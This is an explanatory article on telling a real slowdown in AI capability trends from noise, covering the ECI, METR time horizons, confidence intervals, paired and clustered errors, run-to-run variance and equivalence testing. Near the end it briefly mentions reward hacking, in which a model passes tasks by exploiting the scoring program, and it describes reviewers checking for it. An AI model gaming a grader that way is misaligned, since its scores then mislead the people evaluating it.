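# Detecting a Slowdown in AI Progress from Noisy Data

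## What would a slowdown in AI progress look like in the data?

A slowdown in AI progress is a fall in the rate at which new AI models improve on earlier ones. Nobody can observe that rate directly, so researchers test models as companies release them, score their ability, and plot the scores against the release dates. Such a plot is called a capability time series. Much of the argument over whether AI has "hit a wall" concerns the shape of these plots, and it often relies on little data, such as one model that scored lower than people had hoped or one year in which the line looks a little flatter than the year before. Whether such a pattern is evidence of a slowdown depends on what the scores measure and how much they would scatter if progress were steady.

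### What the points measure

The simplest series tracks accuracy on a single benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A point at 60% means that the model got 60% of that test right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a benchmark separates models only while their scores are in the middle of the scale, because weak and very weak models both score close to zero, and very good and extremely good models both score close to 100%. Models pass through that middle range quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a benchmark usually saturates in one to three years. Any accuracy series will therefore flatten eventually, however fast the models are improving.

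The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is an attempt to get round this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks (41 of them, in Epoch AI's overview of the index), and a point on the series is one model's estimated general capability. The method works a little like chess ratings. It assumes that each model has a single capability number *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, which governs how quickly the benchmark saturates. Leaving aside marks that a model could get by guessing, the expected score is then

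score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The score approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. Epoch AI chooses the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the scores at once, so it can place two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

Epoch AI concedes that an ECI value is "an abstract number" on its own, so it helps to compare it with test scores. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. GPT-5 nano at its high setting has an ECI about three points lower and scored 8% on FrontierMath.

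The remaining series comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Each point is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. In outline, METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. A two-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works alone, and the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

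This series also has an upper limit, though a less obvious one than 100%. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few tasks of that length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

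### Why steady progress is a straight line

On the ECI, a constant rate of progress means gaining the same number of points each year, which is a straight line on a plot with linear axes. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 since August 2025. Constant gains are reasonable to expect on this scale because capability enters the formula above only through the difference *C* − *D*, so a five-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model started. The index also has no upper limit that would force gains to shrink.

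Time horizons grow by multiplication, so a constant rate means a constant doubling time. METR (2026) estimated that horizons since 2023 had doubled every 131 days. At that pace a one-hour horizon becomes two hours, then four, then eight after about 13 months. On an ordinary axis the line sweeps upward, since the last of those doublings adds four hours and the first added only one. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so every doubling takes up the same height and the points fall on a straight line. In symbols, if the horizon starts at *H₀* and the doubling time is *d*,

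H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), and so log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d

The second expression is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/*d*. A doubling time of 131 days gives a slope of about 2.8 doublings a year, or roughly a sevenfold increase. (Whether equal steps on either axis stand for equal amounts of progress is a separate matter; Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units of constant size.)

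### Four claims that people call a slowdown

**A new model falls below the trend.** When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gave its 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, against 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best, Grok 4. GPT-5 was therefore a record-setting model, meaning that it scored higher at release than every earlier model in the series, but it still disappointed some readers. One reply took its horizon at 80% success, 25 minutes, as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a forecast in which horizons grow faster than exponentially. Another comment in the thread gave the horizon of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as only 39 minutes, when o3 and Claude Opus 4 had already reached about 90 and 80 minutes. That result is evidence about Gemini, but very weak evidence about the frontier, which o3 and Opus 4 had already moved.

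Supporting a claim of this kind requires the new model's score with its margin of error, a trend line drawn before the model came out, and the usual scatter of earlier models around that line. If earlier models often landed a third above or below the line, a new model that lands a third below it is ordinary. A researcher who worked on the original time-horizon paper writes on METR's site that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

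A measurement that falls short of a forecast is evidence of a slowdown only if the measured series itself used to climb faster. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, from June to October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete at 80% success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Even if he is right, the forecasts may have been too steep from the start.

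**The slope has dropped.** Growth is still exponential but slower, so progress on a log scale follows a straight but shallower line. For example, time horizons might double every eight months instead of every four. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models one way this could happen. In its model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power for training and experiments, so halving one halves the other. The result assumes that AI does not begin to accelerate its own development through software alone, which the paper acknowledges is contestable.

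Showing that the slope has changed requires several record-setting models on each side of the suspected date. Two are too few, because a line fits any two points exactly and leaves no scatter from which to estimate the error. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' research judgement with that of human experts, considers a break only at dates with at least three models on each side, and three is a bare minimum.

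A model can fall short of a forecast while the trend speeds up, and by one estimate this happened in August 2025. People were reading GPT-5 as a disappointment that month, but ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically.

**Growth is bending downward.** The slope keeps falling, so each doubling takes longer than the last, though horizons can still be rising quickly. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) claims that METR's series is bending this way, and METR disagrees. Detecting a bend takes more data than detecting a single drop in slope. If the line is steep until one year and shallower the next, the cause could be a single setback or the start of a long decline. An analyst needs at least a third stretch, with enough models to estimate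 its slope, to start telling these apart.

**A ceiling is near.** This is the strongest of the four claims, since it specifies a level that the series will approach but never pass, and implies roughly when. A series that approaches a ceiling must bend on the way, and a bend means a lower slope. But a lower slope doesn't imply a ceiling, because growth can continue indefinitely at a slower rate, and a single weak model can appear whether or not progress is slowing. To place a ceiling from the series alone, a researcher needs points from well after the bend began. METR warns that when a fit uses only the early part of an S-shaped curve, small differences in the data can lead to wildly different ceilings. Without those later points, the researcher needs evidence from outside the series, such as a known limit on computing power. Accuracy on a single benchmark is an exception because its ceiling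 is always 100%, so reaching that ceiling doesn't show whether models have stopped improving.

### How noise gets in the way

Suppose a student would get 70% right over many thousands of questions, and a teacher gives her a quiz of 20. She will get 14 right on average, but a score of 12 or 16 would not be surprising, because some of the questions will happen to suit her and others will not. The standard error is the typical distance between her score and the true 70% due only to which questions she happens to get. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, which is two questions. It shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.

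A confidence interval is a range built from the standard error. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so a student who got 14 out of 20 has an interval from roughly 50% to 90%. The 95% means that if the teacher gave many such quizzes and built a range from each one in the same way, about 95% of the ranges would contain the student's true rate.

Now suppose the student's true rate falls from 70% to 60%. To avoid false alarms, the teacher declares a decline only on a score of 10 or lower, which a 70% student would get by bad luck slightly less than 5% of the time. A 60% student scores 10 or lower about 24% of the time, so the teacher will miss the real decline about three times out of four. That 24% is the quiz's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. With 200 questions and an equally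 strict rule, the power rises to about 90%.

The first source of uncertainty in a capability time series is small tests, as in the quiz. The number of useful questions in a test is often smaller than the total, because questions that are far too easy or far too hard for a model add almost no information about it. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test that spreads a thousand questions over a wide range of difficulty has only a few at each level, so the result at any one level is noisy.

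Variation between runs adds to this, since the same model can get different scores on the same test. METR makes six independent runs at each task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last source is the shortage of record-setting models. A test designer can write more questions and pay for more runs, but record-setting models arrive only as fast as companies build them, and not all of them are measured. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models that had no time horizon yet.

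Long-run trends are fairly robust to measurement error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. A systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that shifts all the models together doesn't change the slope. A recent slowdown is much harder to detect, because the evidence comes from a short stretch of the series and is affected by errors that differ from one model to the next. METR's researcher puts the historical error bars at about a factor of two each way. That is one doubling, or 131 days of progress at METR's estimated pace, so measurement error alone can make a model look about four months ahead of or behind the trend.

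For the same reason, "we detected no slowdown" is a much weaker claim than "there was no slowdown". The teacher with the 20-question quiz will usually miss a student's real decline. METR's statement that it has seen no evidence of slowing is the weaker kind of claim. To support the stronger one, an analyst has to show that a slowdown of a given size would have been detectable in the data, most directly by reporting a confidence interval for the new slope divided by the old one.

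In November 2026, METR compared the growth rates of Anthropic's models before and after October 2025, using the company's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores had since grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because the whole interval lies above 1, the estimate rules out a slowdown for this company, index and period. However, the result depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still have argued that there was a single jump and the rate was otherwise unchanged. If the interval had run from 0.6 to 1.5, METR would have detected no slowdown, but the data would still have been consistent with a 40% drop in the pace of progress.

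## When is the difference between two models' scores real?

Many claims of a slowdown rest on the gap between a new model's score and its predecessor's. Chance alone can produce a gap, and the likely size of that gap depends on how many questions the test has, whether the questions are related, whether both models answered the same ones, and how much a model's score varies between runs of the same test.

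### The margin of error on one score

Take a test on which every answer is right (1) or wrong (0), and let *p* be the model's chance of getting a randomly chosen question right. The result on one question averages *p*. It lands 1 − *p* above that average with probability *p*, and *p* below it with probability 1 − *p*, so its variance, the average squared distance from the average, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

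The variances of independent results add, so the number of right answers out of *n* has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing that number by *n* to get a score divides its variance by *n*², and the standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that solves about half of a 43-problem test, the standard error is √(0.25/43), or 7.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 15 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. A model that scores 80% on a 500-question test has a standard error of 1.8 points and an interval of about 3.5 points each way. The interval is narrower mostly because the test has more questions. The higher score accounts for the rest, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50% and shrinks toward either end.

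A model's "true rate" depends on which questions it covers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar, unwritten questions, so the interval describes the model's likely score on that pool. Someone who cares only about these 43 problems can ignore the uncertainty from the draw and consider only variation between runs, but people who argue about progress in mathematics usually care about the pool.

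Readers should also check what a chart's error bars represent. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that AI companies mostly plot one standard error each way, when they plot error bars at all. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time. METR's time-horizon chart was the only one he saw that used 95% intervals.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

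Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 85% on a 500-question test, and only the two totals are public. A's 95% interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%, and B's runs from 81.9% to 88.1%. Because the intervals overlap, many readers would conclude that the difference could be nothing. But the difference has a standard error of its own. When the errors in the two scores are independent, their variances add:

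SE(B − A) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The standard error of the difference here is 2.4 points, so the 95% interval for B's gain is 5 ± 4.7, or roughly 0.3 to 9.7 points. This interval excludes zero, so the gain is statistically significant at the 5% level even though the two models' separate intervals overlap.

The overlap rule is too strict for 95% intervals because it adds standard errors where it should add variances. If two scores have the same standard error, their intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 3.92 standard errors, but a gap of 2.77 (1.96 × √2) is already significant. Arawjo notes that intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. With bars of one standard error, the rule is too lenient. Those bars separate once the gap passes two standard errors, which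 happens about 16% of the time when the models are equally good.

### Comparing the models question by question

Two models are usually tested on the same questions. If their individual answers are available, comparing the models on each question, called a paired difference, is a much better way to judge the gap between them than comparing total scores. Some questions are hard for every model and some are easy for every model, so the choice of questions tends to raise or lower both scores together. Pairing removes this shared effect.

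Suppose model A solves 21 of 43 problems and model B solves 26. B solved 6 that A missed, A solved 1 that B missed, and they had the same result on the other 36. B's gain is 5 problems out of 43, or 11.6 percentage points.

The exact McNemar test uses only the seven problems on which the models differ, since the other 36 favour neither. If the models were equally good, each of those seven would be as likely to go to A as to B, like a fair coin toss. Seven tosses have 128 equally likely outcomes. One gives B all seven problems and seven give B exactly six, so the chance of a result at least this lopsided in B's favour is 8/128. Counting equally lopsided results in A's favour doubles this to 16/128, so two equally good models that differ on seven problems would produce a split at least this lopsided one time in eight (p = 0.125).

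To reach significance on this test, B would need six wins and no losses (a gain of 14 points) or eight wins and one loss (a gain of 16). B may still be the better model. If it truly wins six out of every seven problems on which the two models differ, a test with only seven such problems will give a p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time.

On larger tests, analysts can compute a paired standard error instead. They record the difference on each question as +1, 0 or −1, take the variance of those differences, divide by the number of questions, and take the square root. In the 43-problem example this gives 6.0 points, against 10.7 points from the two totals alone. Miller shows where the saving comes from. Let *x* stand for a model's chance of success on a particular question. Then

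Var(paired) = Var(unpaired) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B) / n

The covariance is positive whenever the two models tend to get the same questions right, and Miller expects this even for unrelated models. The calculation requires no extra testing, but it needs question-by-question results, and companies often publish only the totals.

### When questions come in families

The standard error formula assumes that each question adds new information. Many tests break this assumption. A reading test may ask sixteen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong together. Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, which adds up the products of the deviations of every pair of questions in the same group:

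SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄), summed over all pairs *i* ≠ *j* in the same group

Here *s_i* is the score on question *i* and *s̄* is the average score. If scores within a group rise and fall together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the standard error is close to what the ordinary formula gives.

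Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, a school mathematics test with 250 questions, each translated into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it hardly changed.

A correction of that size can undo a conclusion. Miller imagines two models that score 75.3% and 78.0% on the 2,500 MGSM questions. If the questions were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the 2.7-point gap would be more than twice its standard error. An analysis that accounts for clustering and pairing gives a 95% interval that runs from a 6.1-point lead for the higher-scoring model to a 0.7-point lead for the other, so the higher-scoring model may not be better.

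If a test has *m* questions from each source, and a share *ρ* of the variance lies between sources, then clustering multiplies the variance of the test score by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each of its mathematics templates into many variants. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded how much one small model's score varied. With one variant from each of 100 templates, the standard deviation was 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. The estimated *ρ* was 0.74, which gives a design effect of about 7.7, so those 100 problems provided about as much information as 13 independent ones.

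Real software tasks are less alike. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 public code repositories, and differences between repositories account for only about 3% of the variance in a typical leaderboard entry's results. Even so, scores on 40 tasks from two repositories had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 random tasks, so those 40 tasks give about as much precision as 26 random ones.

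Corrections for clustering need many clusters to be reliable. A bootstrap, which estimates error by redrawing from the data, can account for clustering by redrawing whole repositories. But when the test set came from two repositories, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time, and when it came from one, they never did. Qiu instead estimates *ρ* from other models' earlier results on the benchmark and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the concentrated test sets, these wider intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time when the score was the chance of success on a single attempt.

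### How many questions a test needs

An evaluator can run the calculation backwards, starting from the smallest gain worth detecting. Leaving variation between runs aside for the moment, Miller's sample-size formula is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × ω² / δ²

*δ* is the smallest gain of interest, and *ω*² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' chances of success. The *z* values are 1.96 for a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 for 80% power. With *ω*² = 1/9 and *δ* = 3 points, Miller calculates that 969 independent questions are needed, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

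Miller's example contains a slip. He derives 1/9 from two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, but his variance formula gives 1/12 in that case, which would require about 727 questions. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third, which is plausible, so his advice still holds. More importantly, the number of questions needed is inversely proportional to *δ*², so detecting a 1-point gain takes nine times as many questions as detecting a 3-point gain, or about 8,700 on Miller's figures.

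### Small tests and the bell curve

Most of the calculations above use the normal approximation, which treats errors as if they followed a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this for averages of many independent results, but the approximation is less reliable on a small test, such as the 43-problem example. Dividing the gain of 11.6 points by its paired standard error of 6.0 gives a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, whereas the exact test gives 0.125. The exact test is rather cautious when the models differ on so few problems, but the gap between the two p-values is large enough to change whether the gain is reported as significant.

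Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the approximation by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 artificial tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in total. They then built intervals from each test by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true accuracy.

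With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller tests. The bootstrap also did poorly. The normal approximation fails at the ends of the scale. If a model gets 20 questions out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. For scores just short of perfect, the interval can extend past 100%. With grouped questions, clustered standard errors also gave too little coverage on small tests, and so did the usual methods for comparing two models, paired or not.

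For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of the observed score. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, here that every accuracy is equally likely, and updates it with the results. With *S* right answers out of *N*, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*), and the interval covers its middle 95%. For 20 out of 20, its lower end is also 84%. For paired or grouped results, they recommend Bayesian models that include the pairing or the groups.

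The simulation favors the Bayesian method, because the method's prior matches the way the researchers drew the true accuracies. They reran the experiments with accuracies drawn in other ways and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. Bowyer and colleagues also disagree with Miller less than their paper's title suggests. Miller's formulas suit tests with thousands of questions, as they accept, but frontier benchmarks tend to be small because expert-written problems are expensive.

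### The same model, the same test, another score

Run-to-run variance arises because a language model chooses its words partly at random. It is already inside the formula *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, mixed with the luck of which questions are on the test. Miller separates them. If a model answers each of *n* questions *K* times and the evaluator averages the answers, the variance of the score is

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

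Var(*x*), the between-question part, measures how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question. E[*σ*²], the within-question part, measures how much results vary between attempts at the same question, averaged over the questions. Only the within-question part shrinks as *K* grows.

For a model whose chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the between-question part is 1/12 and the within-question part is 1/6. Two attempts per question cut the total variance by a third and four attempts cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. On the 43-problem test, the standard error falls from 7.6 points with one attempt to 5.4 with four, and it never goes below 4.4. The full sample-size formula replaces *ω*² with *ω*² + *σ*_A²/*K* + *σ*_B²/*K*. With Miller's illustrative values (*ω*² = 1/9, and 1/6 within questions for each model),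 the smallest gains that a paired comparison would detect with 80% power are:

| Questions | 1 attempt each | 10 attempts each | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 28 points | 16 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 8.3 points | 4.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 5.9 points | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |

If more questions can be written, adding them is better than repeating existing ones. Ten attempts at each of 500 questions take 5,000 answers per model and can detect a gain of 4.8 points. One attempt at each of 5,000 questions takes the same number of answers and can detect a gain of 2.6 points. It is a mistake to treat repeated answers as independent, because answers to the same question form a cluster. The right method is to average the answers to each question, then compute the standard error across questions.

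Miller advises against trying to remove the noise with fewer runs by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick the likeliest next word. A model with a 60% chance of success on a question may then get it right every time, and one with a 40% chance may get it wrong every time. This moves the noise into the between-question variance, which repeats cannot reduce. In his example of a true-or-false test, that variance triples.

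### How large the spread is when AI agents take the test

The noise matters most on agentic tests, in which a model works through a task over many steps, running programs and reading the results. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus tested three openly available models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two temperatures and two scaffolds, the programs that pass a model information and carry out its commands. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The standard deviation of the total score between identical runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation.

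At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by more than 4 points about one time in twenty. Runs differ partly because small differences compound. In one case, two runs of a model at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens (the word fragments that models write in) and then diverged. One run searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

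The share of the variance that comes from run-to-run noise differs between agents. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for that score, so run-to-run noise made up about half of the variance. For Devstral-2, which scored 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the share was about a quarter. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point gain about 36. Those runs would show which agent is better on these 500 tasks, but the result might not hold on a different 500.

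The noise is worst when the test is a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each resulting program by the chance that it ranked a late flight above a punctual one. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, more than the spread of 0.0095 between the pairings' averages. They estimated that confirming the differences they saw would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent. When they swapped in a larger model from the same family, the average score rose by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors from zero. Even so, with only one run of each model, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time.

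An agent's total score over many tasks varies less between runs than its score on a single task. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can speed up software, the same agent's reward on the same task varied by 7 to 13 points on average, while its total varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points across three rounds. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only the agents in between changed rank.

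Most of the variation between runs comes from tasks that a model can do only some of the time. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range configuration five times on 32 test points. The configuration passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and was inconsistent on 16. *ORAgentBench* (2026) found that an agent solved 18 of 32 easy tasks at least once in three identical runs, but only 7 in all three. Scores vary less when a model passes or fails nearly every task. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent that operates a computer averaged 90.8% over five runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and its score was identical in all five runs on 48 of the 50 tasks. Scores can be this repeatable partly because the test has become so easy that it no longer separates the newest models.

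### Differences that repetition does not remove

Averaging over many runs reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of testing two models under different conditions. The gap between their scores can be measured precisely and still be partly due to those conditions.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tests how computing resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Anthropic kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and varied the resources in six steps, from strict enforcement of the benchmark's limits to no limits. The share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 points. Up to three times the specified resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes on tasks the agent would have failed anyway, so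 the score barely moved. Beyond that, agents could use memory-intensive approaches that had been impossible before, which made the test easier. On SWE-bench, five times the baseline memory raised scores by 1.54 points in a trial with 227 problems and ten attempts at each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the two setups are known to match, and adds that this uncertainty comes on top of ordinary sampling error.

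Time limits have a similar effect, since an agent that runs out of time fails whatever its ability. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench maintainers used Anthropic's method to recalibrate time, processor and memory limits, and gave every task the same eight-hour limit, which the best models rarely reach. They also removed 8 tasks and fixed 19. Their rules require retesting earlier models after such changes. Anyone who plots scores from different versions together could mistake a change in the test for a change in the pace of progress.

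A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that lasting differences between models accounted for less of the variation in an agent leaderboard than the combined effect of scaffolds, models' strengths on particular benchmarks and their strengths on particular tasks. If two models ran in different scaffolds, the paired test can still be calculated, but it compares each model together with its scaffold, so an improvement in the scaffold can be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

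Some tests have no answer key, so another AI model grades the work. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models grade answers to 29 questions over 50 trials. About 55% of the variance in the grades came from differences between the questions, and the other 45% came from the same grader giving different grades on repeated trials. Averaging over many answers reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, had one AI model grade 200 answers per task ten times. Its 95% intervals were still between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, about the size of the typical gap between neighbouring models in its ranking.

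Changing the grader is a worse problem than noise in its grades. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that upgrading to a newer version of the same grading model shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Averaging repeated grades made scores more stable but no more accurate. A series that runs for two years may use several versions of its grader, and an unannounced switch would shift every later score. The study suggests regrading a fixed set of old answers at regular intervals, and a set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts it found.

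### What it takes to say that a new model is no better

A non-significant gain does not show that the new model is no better than the last one, just as an ordinary score on the 20-question quiz did not rule out a decline. An evaluator needs a separate procedure to claim that two models are equal. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about compressed models said to match the originals.

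The standard equivalence test is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests". The evaluator first chooses a margin *m*, the largest difference that would still count as "the same". One test must then rule out that the new model is better by *m* or more, and the other that it is worse by *m* or more, each with a 5% error rate. In practice, the evaluator computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies between −*m* and +*m*. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a 95% interval, which is stricter. To support the claim that the new model is "no better than the last model", the evaluator only needs to check that the upper end of the interval lies below +*m*.

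Suppose two models each solve 400 of the same 500 tasks, and each solves 25 that the other missed. The paired standard error is 1.4 points, so the 90% interval for the gain runs from −2.3 to +2.3. If the previous release gained 6 points, these results rule out a gain even half that size, and it is fair to say that progress on this test had slowed. Now suppose the two models tie on 43 problems, each solving 3 that the other missed. The interval runs from about −9.5 to +9.5 points, so the tie is compatible with a gain larger than the previous 6 points.

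The equivalence margin largely decides the outcome, so the evaluator has to fix it before seeing the data. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared 10 pairs of model designs and found 5 equivalent with one margin and all 10 equivalent with a margin 50% larger. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared systems on 635 test items and found one equivalent to GPT-5.2 within 5 points, but to Claude Opus 4.6 only within 7. Each system answered only once, so these results don't account for run-to-run variance. Two scores can also differ significantly and still count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026) gave 12 models the same puzzles in English and Korean and detected a language gap for four of them, but no gap exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed as equivalent within a margin of 10.

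For a claim about a slowdown, a sensible margin is the gain that the old pace would have produced, or a stated fraction of it. The number of questions needed follows from a formula much like Miller's, with the margin *m* in place of *δ* and 1.645 in place of 1.96, because the test is one-sided. If two models are equally good, an evaluator might want an 80% chance of showing that the newer one is less than 3 points better. With the table's illustrative variances, that takes about 760 questions if unlimited repeats remove all the run-to-run noise, and about 3,050 if each model answers each question once. With one attempt at each of 43 problems, the smallest gain that the evaluator could expect to rule out is 25 points.

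## How uncertain is one point on a trend of AI capability?

METR estimates each point on its chart by fitting a curve to a thousand or more pass-or-fail results. The estimate is uncertain partly because there are few tasks and partly because it depends on choices in the analysis. Both sources of uncertainty matter most for the newest and strongest models, which are also the ones people cite when arguing about a slowdown.

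### How METR turns passes and failures into a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The version it adopted in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are short software tasks, 157 come from a broader collection called HCAST, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The 228 tasks are grouped into 79 families of one to 20 similar tasks. The shortest task takes a person about a second, and none takes longer than 30 hours.

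METR first assigns each task a length. It times hired professionals on the task, typically collecting about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on a logarithmic scale (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.

The model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for reward hacking, in which the model passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task.

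Next, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *t*. The curve is easiest to read in terms of odds:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

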